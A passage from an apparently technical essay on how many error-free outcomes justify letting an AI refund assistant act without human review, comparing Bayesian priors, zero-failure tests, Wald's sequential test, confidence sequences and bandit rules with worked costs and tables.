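The 8.3 percent also misleads if the shop treats it as a known rate when forecasting several refunds. If each of the next ten refunds had an independent 8.3 percent chance of being wrong, all ten would be right 42 percent of the time. The correct figure under the uniform prior is 52 percent, because all ten share one unknown error rate, and if that rate is low, they will probably all be right. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain that the posterior average is the right number for the next case, but a forecast for several later cases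 needs the whole posterior distribution.

### Eight, fifteen or forty-nine

The shop can now ask how many clean outcomes each method requires before its figure falls below 6 percent.

| Figure the shop compares with 6% | After 10 clean outcomes | Clean outcomes needed | Outcomes needed if one is an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error rate, Jeffreys prior | 4.5% | 8 | 25 |
| Expected error rate, uniform prior | 8.3% | 15 | 32 |
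| One-sided 95% Wilson bound | 21.3% | 43 | 72 |
| One-sided 95% exact bound | 25.9% | 49 | 78 |

Three managers who have seen the same ten error-free refunds and agree on every cost can still disagree about when to let the assistant act. One who uses the Jeffreys prior would let it act now. One who uses the uniform prior would wait for five more error-free refunds, and one who wants the exact bound on the error rate to be below 6 percent would wait for 39 more.

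The difference matters if the assistant is bad at foreign gifts. If it gets 10 percent wrong, it has a 43 percent chance of getting the first 8 right and a 21 percent chance of getting the first 15 right, but less than a 1 percent chance of getting the first 49 right. But if a reviewed trial costs 4 dollars, as an escalation does, 49 trials cost 164 dollars more than 8. A shop with 30 foreign gifts a year would also need more than a year and a half to complete 49 trials.

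A single error sets back all four calculations. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) compares two responses to a first failure. In the Bayesian response, the predicted chance of success drops modestly, while under a confidence-based rule, a hypothesis accepted after an unbroken run of successes is abandoned. A shop that promotes the assistant after 49 error-free outcomes has to decide in advance whether one error means restarting the count or continuing to 78 outcomes.

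Statisticians don't agree on a default prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour the uniform prior among those meant to add no information, while Brown and colleagues base their recommended Bayesian interval on the Jeffreys prior. Winkler and colleagues show that a Beta(a, a) prior with a small enough a can bring the estimate after a record with no errors as close to zero as one likes. With Beta(0.05, 0.05), the shop could let the assistant act after one correct refund.

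*Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) describes a different prior that Jeffreys himself proposed in 1961. It puts extra weight on the two extremes, always right and always wrong, and spreads the rest evenly. This could suit an assistant that either knows the exchange-rate rule or doesn't. If each extreme gets an extra quarter of the weight, ten clean outcomes leave an 11 in 13 chance that the assistant is always right, and an expected error rate of 1.3 percent. Four clean outcomes would be enough for the assistant to act. If the eleventh refund then went wrong, the expected error rate would rise to 15.4 percent.

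### The argument against any minimum

One can argue that the shop needs no minimum count at all. The argument has three premises:

1. Losses add up linearly, so two wrong refunds are exactly twice as bad as one.
2. The posterior correctly states what the system should believe about its error rate.
3. Only the present task matters.

If the error rate e were known, the expected loss from acting would be eL. When e is uncertain, the expected loss is the average of eL over the posterior. Because L is fixed, this equals L times the average error rate, so the spread of the posterior doesn't affect it. The assistant should therefore act if its expected error rate is below 6 percent, however few outcomes that estimate is based on. On this view, 8 and 15 are only the numbers of outcomes at which the expected error rate falls below 6 percent under two particular priors.

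In a 1999 paper on "the irrelevance of inference", Karl Claxton similarly argued that the choice between medical treatments should depend on their expected net benefit, whether or not the difference between them is statistically significant. The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* discusses the paper.

Two more task classes at the shop, exchanges and warranty claims, test the argument. The assistant has handled 10,000 exchanges and got 400 wrong, which is 4 percent. It has never handled a warranty claim. The manager thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it understands the warranty terms and will get 1 percent of claims wrong, and a 10 percent chance that it misreads a clause and will get 31 percent wrong. The expected error rate is again 4 percent. In both classes, acting costs 3.20 dollars a task on average and escalating costs 4.80, so by the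 argument, the assistant should act in both.

For one task, the shop faces the same risk either way. It has a 4 percent chance of losing 80 dollars and otherwise loses nothing. Many people would still trust the exchanges more.

The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight. The philosopher Karl Popper saw a paradox here, since evidence can accumulate without changing the probability, so it seems irrelevant. *Ideal evidence, relevance and second-order probabilities* answers that evidence can be relevant without changing the probability. Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, instead answers the paradox by measuring weight by how imprecise the probability is.

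At the shop, the weight affects how much another outcome changes the expected error rate. One error on a warranty claim raises the rate for that class from 4 to 24 percent, because the manager now has good reason to suspect a misread clause, while one more error on an exchange raises the rate for exchanges from 4.00 to 4.01 percent. Whether this difference should affect the decision depends on the three premises.

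### When many errors come together

The two classes are no longer equivalent if the assistant handles 100 tasks before the shop learns how any of them turned out. The expected loss is 320 dollars in both. With exchanges, the assistant will almost certainly make fewer than 13 mistakes. With warranty claims, there is a 10 percent chance that it has misread the clause, in which case it will make about 31 mistakes, costing 2,480 dollars.

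Suppose the shop's payment provider charges a 5,000 dollar penalty when a month's wrong payments exceed 1,000 dollars. The exchanges still cost about 320 dollars on average, but the warranty claims now cost 820. Escalating all 100 would cost 480, so the shop should escalate the warranty claims and leave the exchanges to the assistant.

A Bayesian would reply that the calculation should include the penalty as part of the loss. Similarly, a shop that dislikes large losses can count them at more than their dollar value. The shop can then still decide by expected cost, without requiring a minimum number of past outcomes. If the manager had good reason to think that the error rate on warranty claims was between 3 and 5 percent, the shop could let the assistant handle all 100 without any past outcomes. This reply is right, but it requires the shop to assess how errors might cluster, which the expected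 error rate alone doesn't show.

### Answering to someone else

A shop may also have to justify its decision to people who don't share its prior. If a warranty payment goes wrong, a record of 10,000 cases is a better answer to a customer or an auditor than the shop's own prior confidence. Courts face a similar demand, and *The Burdens of Proof* (2016) connects Keynes's idea of weight to the goals of adjudication.

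The Bayesian can treat lost trust as another cost. If an error made without a record of past outcomes costs the shop more than 40 dollars on top of the usual 80, escalating becomes cheaper at an expected error rate of 4 percent. This accounts for the shop's concern about its reputation, but an auditor still needs a way to check the decision without relying on the manager's prior. An auditor can count 49 clean outcomes, so a required minimum number of outcomes is useful as a public rule even if it isn't the cheapest policy for the shop.

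### Priors that may be wrong

The premise about the posterior is the weakest of the three during a cold start, because after a few outcomes the posterior still depends mostly on the prior. If the manager expects a 4 percent error rate on new classes and the true average is 10 percent, the shop loses 3.20 dollars on every task it should have escalated. An assistant's own prior may be no better, since the language models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested usually overestimated their own accuracy.

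Franklin's *Resurrecting Logical Probability* gives three replies to the complaint that priors are arbitrary. The first is that disagreement about priors doesn't matter, within limits, because they are imprecise or carry little weight. That is true for the exchanges, but not for a class with ten outcomes. The second is that logic can separate reasonable priors from unreasonable ones. This reply helps more because, as Winkler and colleagues point out, the uniform and Jeffreys priors both put half their weight on rates above 50 percent, and few people would believe that a refund assistant is as likely as not to have an error rate that high. The third is that people with different priors usually have different background information. The manager and the auditor could then compare what they know, including how the assistant does on related tasks.

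If they still disagree, they can use several priors at once. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) does this for equipment failures, after finding that estimates varied alarmingly with the prior when some kinds of failure had never occurred. If the shop accepts both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior and lets the assistant act only when both give an expected error rate below 6 percent, the assistant needs 15 clean outcomes. This rule again sets a minimum count, but the count depends on which priors the shop accepts.

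Winkler and colleagues show that using the upper bound instead of a prior can make an illness seem less likely, even though it can look like the cautious choice. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of the researchers, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after the test had given about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8 percent with the upper bound as the test's false-positive rate, compared with 5.3 percent with the posterior average.

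The shop could make a similar mistake when comparing the assistant with a recent hire. Suppose each has handled ten foreign gifts without an error, and the manager has the same prior for both. Their expected error rates are then equal, so escalating to the hire costs 4 dollars and prevents no errors on average. But a manager who uses the 25.9 percent bound for the assistant and the 8.3 percent average for the hire will escalate because the assistant looks worse.

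### Tasks still to come

The assumption that only the present task matters is wrong whenever the shop expects more tasks of the same kind. Another outcome can change how the shop handles later warranty claims, but hardly how it handles exchanges. Having a person check a warranty claim may therefore be worthwhile even though it is cheaper today for the system to act alone. *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) likewise considers whether to approve health technologies together with decisions about further research.

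Bayesians accept this and add the value of learning to the calculation, which also gives them an answer to a problem that troubled Keynes. According to *On Keynes's conception of the Weight of Evidence*, he doubted that weight was of much practical use because he saw no rational way to decide when to stop collecting evidence. The Bayesian rule is to stop when another outcome would cost more than it is expected to save on later tasks. A shop with three warranty claims a year will reach that point after far fewer claims than one with 30,000, even if both start from the same prior.

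## How a minimum number of observations is chosen

The 49 clean outcomes that an auditor could count come from a short formula. Let ε be the highest error rate the shop will tolerate, here the break-even rate of 6 percent. Promotion means letting the assistant handle a task class without review, and δ is the risk the shop accepts of promoting a class whose true error rate is ε or higher. As in the calculation of the upper bound, the chance of N clean outcomes in a row is (1 − ε)^N if the error rate is ε, and lower if the rate is higher. Setting this chance to δ and solving for N gives

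N = ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε)

rounded up to a whole number. The confidence level is 1 − δ.

| Tolerated error rate ε | N at 90% confidence | N at 95% confidence | N at 99% confidence | 3/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 | 30 |
| 6% | 38 | 49 | 75 | 50 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 60 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 | 150 |

The last column gives 3/ε, which is the rule of three solved for the number of observations, and it is one too high in every row. The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule applies only at 95 percent confidence, so *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* prefers a formula that lets researchers choose another level.

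N depends on the shop's costs because ε does. If an error costs 400 dollars, the break-even rate is 2 percent and the shop needs 149 outcomes. If an error costs 20 dollars, the rate is 21 percent and 13 outcomes are enough.

Engineers call this a zero-failure test. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, adapt it to software that estimates whether a shopper is old enough to buy restricted goods. For 95 percent confidence that the software catches at least 95 percent of underage shoppers, the formula gives 58.4 cases, which they round up to 60. For a catch rate of at least 99.8 percent, at the same confidence, they use 1,500. They treat the formula as a rule of thumb because it assumes that every case is equally likely to go wrong, but a 17-year-old is easier to mistake for an adult than a 12-year-old. This matters less in the refund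 example if the shop's 49 trials are a random sample of future refunds, because ε is then the average error rate over easy and hard refunds.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues also choose the software's age cutoff after the test, at a level where no underage case passes, and they concede that this can make the software look more reliable than it is. A shop has the same problem if it rewrites the assistant's instructions until the assistant gets 49 stored refunds right, and it needs 49 new refunds to test the final instructions.

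### Thirty cases

The popular convention that 30 cases are enough has more to do with the accuracy of approximations than with the risk of an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, for example, recommends the rule of three for samples larger than 30, where 3/n is close to the exact bound. That bound can still be too high to act on, since 30 outcomes without an error rule out only error rates above 9.5 percent.

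An assistant with a 2 percent error rate has a 55 percent chance of completing 30 cases without a failure. If each error costs a shop 400 dollars, 2 percent is the break-even rate, so a shop that promotes assistants after 30 cases without a failure would more often than not promote one that only breaks even. An assistant with a 6 percent error rate would pass 16 percent of the time, about three times the risk the shop meant to accept. If each error costs 20 dollars, 30 cases are more than twice as many as the shop needs.

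In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) object to the common rule of ten clean approvals because it leaves the upper bound on the failure rate at 25.9 percent.

### What a clean record costs a good system

The formula limits the risk of promoting a bad assistant but not the risk of turning away a good one. An assistant that gets only 1 percent of foreign gifts wrong will complete 49 trials without an error 61 percent of the time. The other 39 percent of the time, the shop keeps paying a person $4.80 a task when the assistant would cost 80 cents. An assistant with a 2 percent error rate, like the one that already handles ordinary refunds, fails this test more often than it passes.

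The shop can allow a few errors if it collects more outcomes. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) writes such a plan as a pair (n, c), where a system passes if it fails at most c of n trials. In each plan below, an assistant with a 6 percent error rate has less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

| Errors allowed | Trials | Chance of passing at 1% error rate | Chance of passing at 2% error rate |
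|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 61% | 37% |
| 1 | 78 | 82% | 54% |
| 2 | 103 | 92% | 66% |
| 3 | 127 | 96% | 75% |

A single unlucky case can also distort a zero-failure test. In a simulation by Ivrissimtzis and colleagues, one outlier among 600 underage cases pushed the cutoff up to an estimated age of 26.9, compared with 25.1 in a test with 1,500 cases. The higher cutoff let 71 percent of adults through without a manual check, while the lower one let 77 percent through. The researchers still prefer zero failures for their purpose, because they can repeat the test cheaply and control the quality of the cases. The shop has to wait for customers to supply its cases and pay a person to review each one, so it has more reason to allow an error.

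How often a good system passes depends mainly on how far it is from the limit, as *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023) explains for medical components. Cho and Sun (2026) prove a general version in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, which studies how many answers experts must evaluate before a company can let an AI workflow release answers unreviewed. The number grows with the inverse square of the margin between the workflow's error rate and the tolerated rate, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the evaluations needed. Cho and Sun also prove that no other procedure can avoid this growth.

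For the shop, an assistant with a 1 percent error rate needs 103 outcomes for a 92 percent chance of passing. One with a 3.5 percent error rate needs roughly 600 for a chance near 90 percent, partly because its error rate is half as far below the shop's limit and partly because its error count varies more. *Acceptance or Rejection of Lots* (2025), on the inspection of batches of goods, gives a plan of a similar size, which distinguishes 2 percent defects from 5 percent by inspecting 381 items and allowing at most 12 defects. An assistant exactly at the shop's limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, however many outcomes the shop collects.

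### Starting the count again after a failure

A manager who doesn't want to reject an assistant for one mistake may reset the count to zero and wait for 49 outcomes in a row without an error. This gives the assistant unlimited attempts, even though it looks stricter than allowing an error.

A proof in *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026) applies to any series of independent trials with a fixed chance of success, p. The number of failures before the first run of k successes follows a geometric distribution with parameter p^k. The count restarts after each failure, and each new attempt has probability p^k of reaching k successes in a row. A system that sometimes succeeds will therefore eventually pass a test that requires such a run, if it can keep trying.

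An assistant with a 6 percent error rate has a 4.8 percent chance of completing 49 trials in a row without an error. The 95 percent confidence figure comes from this calculation and applies only to the first attempt. If the count restarts after each error, the assistant has a 19 percent chance of passing within 98 trials and about a 50 percent chance of passing by its fourteenth attempt.

| True error rate | Average trials until 49 correct in a row |
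|---|---|
| 1% | 64 |
| 2% | 85 |
| 6% | 329 |
| 10% | about 1,740 |
| 20% | about 280,000 |

The restart rule only delays bad systems, and the delay is longer when tasks in the class arrive less often. At 100 tasks a day, an assistant that gets 10 percent of them wrong would pass in less than three weeks on average. At a few tasks a week, someone would probably replace it before it passed.

Restarting makes more sense if the shop repairs the assistant after each failure, because the old outcomes then describe a different version. But each new version adds another chance of passing by luck. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses this for agents that propose changes to themselves. A controller divides a total error risk of 5 percent among all the checks it will make. In a worked example with three tests, each of the first candidate's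 checks gets a risk of about 0.5 percent, which leaves part of the total for later candidates. The paper also requires the controller to fix the passing margins in advance.

The shop could give its first version 61 percent of the total risk, its second version a quarter of that share, its third a ninth, and so on. These shares never add up to more than 100 percent. The first version would then need 57 clean outcomes, the second 79 and the third 92. The chance of ever promoting a version with an error rate of 6 percent or more would stay below 5 percent, however many repairs the shop made.

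### Checking after every outcome

Suppose the shop keeps all its outcomes, recalculates the exact 95 percent upper bound after each new one, and promotes the assistant as soon as the bound falls below 6 percent. That happens after 49 outcomes with no errors, 78 with one, 103 with two or 127 with three. Each of these is a valid test if it is the only one the shop uses. If the shop uses them all, an assistant with a 6 percent error rate has a 7.3 percent chance of promotion by the 78th outcome and a 10.5 percent chance by the 127th. If the shop keeps checking forever, the chance approaches 100 percent.

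Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the shop check the record after every outcome because the test's limits account for repeated checks. The shop picks an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, say 1 and 6 percent. After each outcome, it calculates how many times more probable the whole record would be at 6 percent than at 1 percent. A clean outcome multiplies this ratio by 0.94/0.99, and an error multiplies it by 6.

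The limits depend on the risks the shop accepts. Suppose it accepts a 5 percent risk of promoting an assistant with a 6 percent error rate and a 10 percent risk of rejecting one with a 1 percent error rate. It then promotes the assistant when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.90, or 1/18, and rejects it when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. Between those limits, it collects another outcome.

Without errors, the ratio falls to one eighteenth after 56 outcomes. It takes about 35 correct outcomes to offset one error, so an assistant with one error needs 91 correct outcomes in total. An assistant with two errors in its first 27 outcomes is rejected.

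Wald's limits are approximate because the ratio usually overshoots them. An exact calculation for the shop gives a 5.2 percent chance of promoting an assistant with a 6 percent error rate and a 5.4 percent chance of rejecting one with a 1 percent error rate. The test takes about 78 outcomes on average if the error rate is 1 percent and about 45 if it is 6 percent. The fixed plan that allows two errors has roughly similar risks but takes all 103 outcomes, unless a third error ends it early.

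*AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's sequential test to check whether an AI agent has become worse. In its example, a test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109 to tell a 90 percent pass rate from an 80 percent one. Wald's test needs about 52 on average if the agent is still at 90 percent and about 34 if it has dropped to 80 percent. By the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, which the paper cites, no sequential test with the same error risks needs fewer trials on average at either rate.

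Wald's test gives much weaker guarantees when the true error rate lies between the two rates. If an assistant gets 2.8 percent of foreign gifts wrong, its correct answers move the ratio toward one limit as fast, on average, as its errors move it toward the other. The ratio can then stay between the limits for a long time, and the test ends in promotion only about half the time, although promoting would save the shop money. *A New Sampling Method Base on Sequential Tests* (2024), on checking batches of spare parts, caps the number of items so that the inspection must end. A shop that uses a cap also needs a default for a class that is still undecided when the cap is reached, and the cautious default is to leave that class with people.

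### Bounds that stay valid

A related method drops the rejection limit and lets the shop check for as long as it likes. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets against the claim that the assistant's error rate is 6 percent. At fair odds, the gambler's money is multiplied by 0.99/0.94 after each clean outcome and by 1/6 after each error. If the true rate is 6 percent or higher, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20.

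The shop can therefore promote the assistant when the gambler has 20 dollars, which takes 58 clean outcomes, plus about 35 more for each error. That is nine more clean outcomes than the one-time test requires, but the shop can check after every refund, indefinitely. On average, at most 5 percent of classes with an error rate of 6 percent or more will ever pass, whereas under the restart rule they all eventually pass.

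A confidence sequence applies this idea to every possible error rate at once. It gives a new upper bound after each outcome, with at least a 95 percent chance that none of the bounds ever falls below the true rate. To calculate the bounds, the shop runs a separate bet against each possible rate and drops any rate whose bet reaches 20 dollars.

The bet that needed 58 outcomes works best if the assistant's error rate is near 1 percent. A gambler who has no guess about the error rate, and so spreads the stake evenly over all rates from 0 to 100 percent, needs 127 clean outcomes before the upper bound falls below 6 percent.

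*E-valuator* (2025) uses a similar test within a single agent run. After a verifier scores each step, the test can flag the run as likely to end in a wrong answer, while keeping the false alarm rate below a chosen limit. This could help the shop stop one bad refund, but it doesn't count outcomes toward promoting a class.

### Many classes and slow ones

A 5 percent risk per class adds up when the shop tests many classes. If it opens 20 new classes and the assistant's error rate is just over 6 percent in each, the chance that at least one class passes the 49-outcome test is about 63 percent.

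The simplest correction divides the total risk by the number of classes. Each class then gets a risk of 0.25 percent and needs 97 clean outcomes instead of 49. Holm's procedure, which Cho and Sun use in a weighted form to choose among release rules, is a little less demanding. The shop ranks the classes by the strength of their records. The strongest record has to pass at one twentieth of the total risk, the next at one nineteenth, and so on until one fails. If every other class has passed, the last class needs only 49 clean outcomes.

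This guarantee isn't worth the cost for most shops. For a class with a true error rate of 1%, 48 extra reviewed trials cost $192 more than letting the assistant act. A wrongly promoted class with a 7% error rate costs the shop only 80 cents more per task than escalation. The stricter count is worthwhile if a single wrong promotion could do serious harm, or if the shop has promised an auditor that there will be none.

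The 5 percent limits the share of bad classes that pass, not the share of promoted classes that are bad. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* lists the two as separate risks. If 80 of 100 classes have a 7 percent error rate and the other 20 have a 1 percent error rate, the 49-outcome test promotes on average about two of the 80 and twelve of the 20. About 16 percent of the promoted classes should have stayed with people. To predict that share, the shop needs a prior, which is an estimate of how many of its new classes are likely to be good.

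Some classes of task will never reach the minimum number of observations. If a shop handles one return a month for gifts bought in a particular currency, it needs just over four years to collect 49 outcomes and more than eight to collect 97. By then it will probably have replaced the model several times, and each new version needs its own record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) draws the same conclusion about rare failures with grave consequences, which may require more observations than a deployment can ever collect. In that case, even a local record with no failures can't justify wider autonomy.

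Promoting an assistant with a 1 percent error rate to handle the monthly refund would save the shop only 48 dollars a year, so a person can keep handling it. The problem is harder for a shop with hundreds of such classes, because together they may make up much of its work, yet none accumulates enough of a record on its own.

### Promotion rules in current practice

GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, advises companies to set an explicit accuracy or success rate that an agent must reach "over enough instances" before they give it more freedom. It doesn't say how many instances are enough, but the advice at least makes a company choose the rate before it sees the results. GitLab also suggests that once an agent reaches that rate, reviewers should ask why it hasn't been given more autonomy. That is a good question after 49 outcomes without a failure, but after ten it would push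 a company to expand the agent's autonomy too early.

Jarmak discusses a practitioner's suggestion to promote an agent when people approve about 95 percent of its proposals unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports the cutoff. The cutoff also doesn't account for how many proposals people have reviewed. An agent with 19 of 20 proposals approved unchanged meets it, but at 95 percent confidence its true modification rate could be as high as 22 percent. With 190 of 200, the upper bound is about 8 percent. If every modification corrected an error, it would take roughly 1,600 outcomes at this approval rate to show that the error rate is below 6 percent, because the observed rate of 5 percent is so close to that limit.

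Jarmak recommends separate records for each class of action, since hundreds of clean service restarts are not evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords. The team first decides how large a difference in failures would change its decision, then calculates how many observations it needs to detect that difference. The shop's 49 or 103 comes from the same reasoning. This takes more work than copying a percentage, but the team can say what the count is for.

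A score threshold sometimes has no effect beyond that of a minimum count. In *Imitation Holds a Key to Evolution* (2026), an agent promotes a learned action after two confirmed successes and only if its score exceeds 0.7. With s successes and no failures, the score is (s + 1)/(s + 2), the expected success rate under a uniform prior, so two successes already give 0.75. The paper proves that the threshold adds no delay for an action without failures, so the two-success minimum alone determines when the agent promotes it.

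Weber and Taneja (2026), who work at Pheo, a company that develops software for controlling agents, set out a fuller rule in *The Digital Apprentice*. The rule is based on how often people correct the agent in successive windows of N outputs, measured separately for each skill. For the agent to move up a level after the initial observation period, its correction rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. A person must also authorise the move, and if a validated quality scorer is available, enough outputs must pass it. A high correction rate, or too much uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, triggers demotion without anyone's approval.

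The requirement of strict improvement is a mistake. If nobody has corrected the agent since the start, its rate is zero and can't go lower, so a perfect agent never moves up. Requiring only that the rate has not risen would fix this. Strict improvement also favours worse agents among those whose rates are steady. With windows of 49 outputs, an agent that always needs corrections 1 percent of the time would meet the requirement by luck in about 26 percent of comparisons, and one that needs them 10 percent of the time would meet it in about 43 percent. The fixed limit should stop the worse agent, but Weber and Taneja give no value for it or for N. Their pilot used a language model to score output quality on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and didn't test whether the rule promotes the right skills.

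Automatic demotion is the better part of their design because it needs much less evidence than promotion. If the true error rate were 1 percent, three errors in a row would occur about once in a million outcomes. *Acceptance or Rejection of Lots* makes this calculation for defective goods. A shop that sees three errors in a row can therefore send that class of tasks back to people without waiting for a full sample.

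Cho and Sun give the most complete derivation of a minimum count. One model writes an answer, another scores it, and the company releases the answer if the score is high enough within a limited number of attempts. Before deployment, experts judge a sample of the answers the company would have released. For each combination of score threshold and attempt limit, the method calculates the probability of seeing as few errors as the experts found if the true error rate were at the tolerated level. It approves the combination if that probability is small enough after Holm's correction. With no errors and a single combination, this is the shop's 49-outcome test. The company uses the approved combination that releases the most answers. If none is approved, people handle everything.

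Cho and Sun tried the method on questions about financial reports, with a tolerated error rate of 5 percent. As expert evaluations accumulated, the average share of questions the workflow answered alone rose from 2.5 to 24.2 percent, with errors in about 1.2 percent of released answers. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either had error rates above 5 percent or released at most 1.3 percent of answers. The guarantee applies only if the models and the mix of tasks stay the same after the evaluation, so a company that updates its models has to collect new judgments.

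Many people who use agents set no explicit minimum. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval of each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Anthropic notes that part of the increase may come from people adjusting the default settings to their taste.

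The same people also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for a programmer who sees the code as the agent writes it, but the refund shop has nobody watching once it stops reviewing a class. A session count also mixes tasks the agent has done hundreds of times with tasks it has never tried.

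## Trying a new task or leaving it to a person: bandit methods

With a minimum count, the shop knows when it has tested the assistant enough, but not whether the test is worth running. If the shop expects only 60 more foreign gifts, 49 trials would leave only 11 gifts that could benefit from the result. Statisticians study this trade-off as a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler learns about a machine only by playing it, so looking for the best one means spending money on machines that may be worse.

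*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) defines the problem in general terms. In each round, a learner chooses one of several actions, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. Its regret is how much less reward it gets than it would have by always choosing the single best arm.

The shop has two choices, or arms. Escalating a refund costs a known average of 4.80 dollars. Letting the assistant act costs an average of 80 dollars times an unknown error rate. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the assistant has understood the exchange-rate rule and gets 1 percent of foreign gifts wrong, and a 30 percent chance that it has misread the rule and gets 30 percent wrong. The expected error rate is then 9.7 percent, so letting the assistant act on one refund costs 7.76 dollars on average, 2.96 dollars more than escalating it.

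A shop that minimises the cost of each refund will therefore escalate. Unless somebody records what the assistant would have done, the shop will escalate the next foreign gift for the same reason. This can continue forever, even though there is a 70 percent chance that the assistant would save the shop 4 dollars a task. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives an example of the same problem. After one trip, a learner estimates that three routes cost 14, 13 and 14, and it keeps taking the second route, although the first actually costs 12.

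### Three standard rules and an empty record

Explore-then-commit is the simplest way out of the trap. The assistant handles a fixed number of refunds, say five, regardless of how the early ones turn out. The shop then compares the assistant's average cost with a person's 4.80 dollars and gives all later refunds to the cheaper option. Even one error in five is an observed error rate of 20 percent, which makes the assistant the more expensive option, so the shop keeps using it only if all five refunds are right.

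An upper-confidence-bound rule calculates the highest average reward consistent with each arm's outcomes so far, and picks the arm for which it is highest. Despite the rule's name, this means using the lower bound on the assistant's error rate, because fewer errors mean a higher reward. With no outcomes, that bound is 0 percent. Acting might cost nothing, so the assistant acts. If the first refund goes wrong, the exact 95 percent lower bound rises to 5 percent, which is still below the break-even rate of 6 percent, so the assistant acts again. If the second also goes wrong, the bound rises to 22 percent and the shop escalates. Many versions of the rule slowly widen the range as rounds go by, so an abandoned arm eventually gets another try.

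Thompson sampling draws one error rate at random from the posterior and treats it as the true rate for one task. With the manager's prior, the first draw is 1 percent with probability 0.7, and the assistant does the task. Otherwise the draw is 30 percent, and the task goes to a person. As outcomes come in, the posterior shifts and one of the two draws becomes rare.

| Rule | No outcomes | After one correct refund | After one wrong refund |
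|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit, five trials | Act | Act | Act |
| Upper confidence bound on reward, 95% | Act | Act | Act |
| Thompson sampling | Act with probability 70% | Act with probability 77% | Act with probability 7% |
| Lowest expected cost for this task | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |
| Act only if the error rate is below 6% with 95% confidence | Escalate | Escalate | Escalate |

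The second and last rows use the same kind of interval, which runs from 0 to 100 percent when there are no past outcomes. The optimistic rule uses the bottom of the interval and assigns the task to the assistant, while the cautious rule uses the top and assigns it to a person.

Optimism is justified in the bandit setting because a learner that is too optimistic about an arm will try it and find out, whereas one that is too pessimistic will avoid the arm and never correct the mistake. Optimism works well when a failed try does little harm, as when a news site shows an article that nobody clicks on. It is less attractive at the shop, where a failed try costs 80 dollars. The standard versions of the upper-confidence-bound rule and Thompson sampling also don't account for how few tasks may be left. The upper-confidence-bound rule would let the assistant act on the last foreign gift the shop will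 ever receive, and Thompson sampling would do so 70 percent of the time, although nothing learned from that refund could be useful.

### What five trials are worth

Whether the shop should experiment depends on how many foreign gifts it expects. Suppose the assistant handles five without review and the shop promotes it only if all five are right. The trials cost 5 × 2.96 = 14.80 dollars more than escalating. An assistant with a 1 percent error rate passes 95 percent of the time, and one with a 30 percent error rate passes 17 percent of the time. Once promoted, the good assistant saves 4 dollars a task compared with escalating, and the bad one loses 19.20. Each refund after the trial therefore gains

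0.7 × 0.951 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.168 × 19.20 = 1.69 dollars

on average. It takes nine such refunds to recover 14.80 dollars, so the trial pays off if the shop expects at least 14 foreign gifts in total.

| Foreign gifts expected | Average gain from five trials | Best number of trials | Average gain with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −$6 | 0 | $0 |
| 30 | $28 | 6 | $29 |
| 100 | $146 | 9 | $185 |
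| 1,000 | $1,671 | 12 | $2,338 |

The gain grows roughly in proportion to the volume, but the best number of trials grows slowly. It stays far below 49 because the manager assumes the error rate is either 1 or 30 percent, and a few refunds are enough to tell those two rates apart. If the rate were actually 8 percent, the assistant would still pass a 12-refund trial more than a third of the time.

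Only refunds handled by the same version of the assistant count toward the total. If the shop gets 30 refund requests for foreign gifts a year and replaces the model every six months, each version handles 15. Five trials then gain the shop about 2 dollars, which is hardly worth the trouble of keeping records.

The result is also sensitive to the prior. If the manager considers the two error rates equally likely, five trials produce a net gain only after 137 foreign gifts. Eight trials would then be the best choice for a small class, but they still need 56 gifts to produce a net gain. A manager who isn't sure whether the chance of a good assistant is 50 or 70 percent can't tell whether a class of 40 tasks is worth experimenting on.

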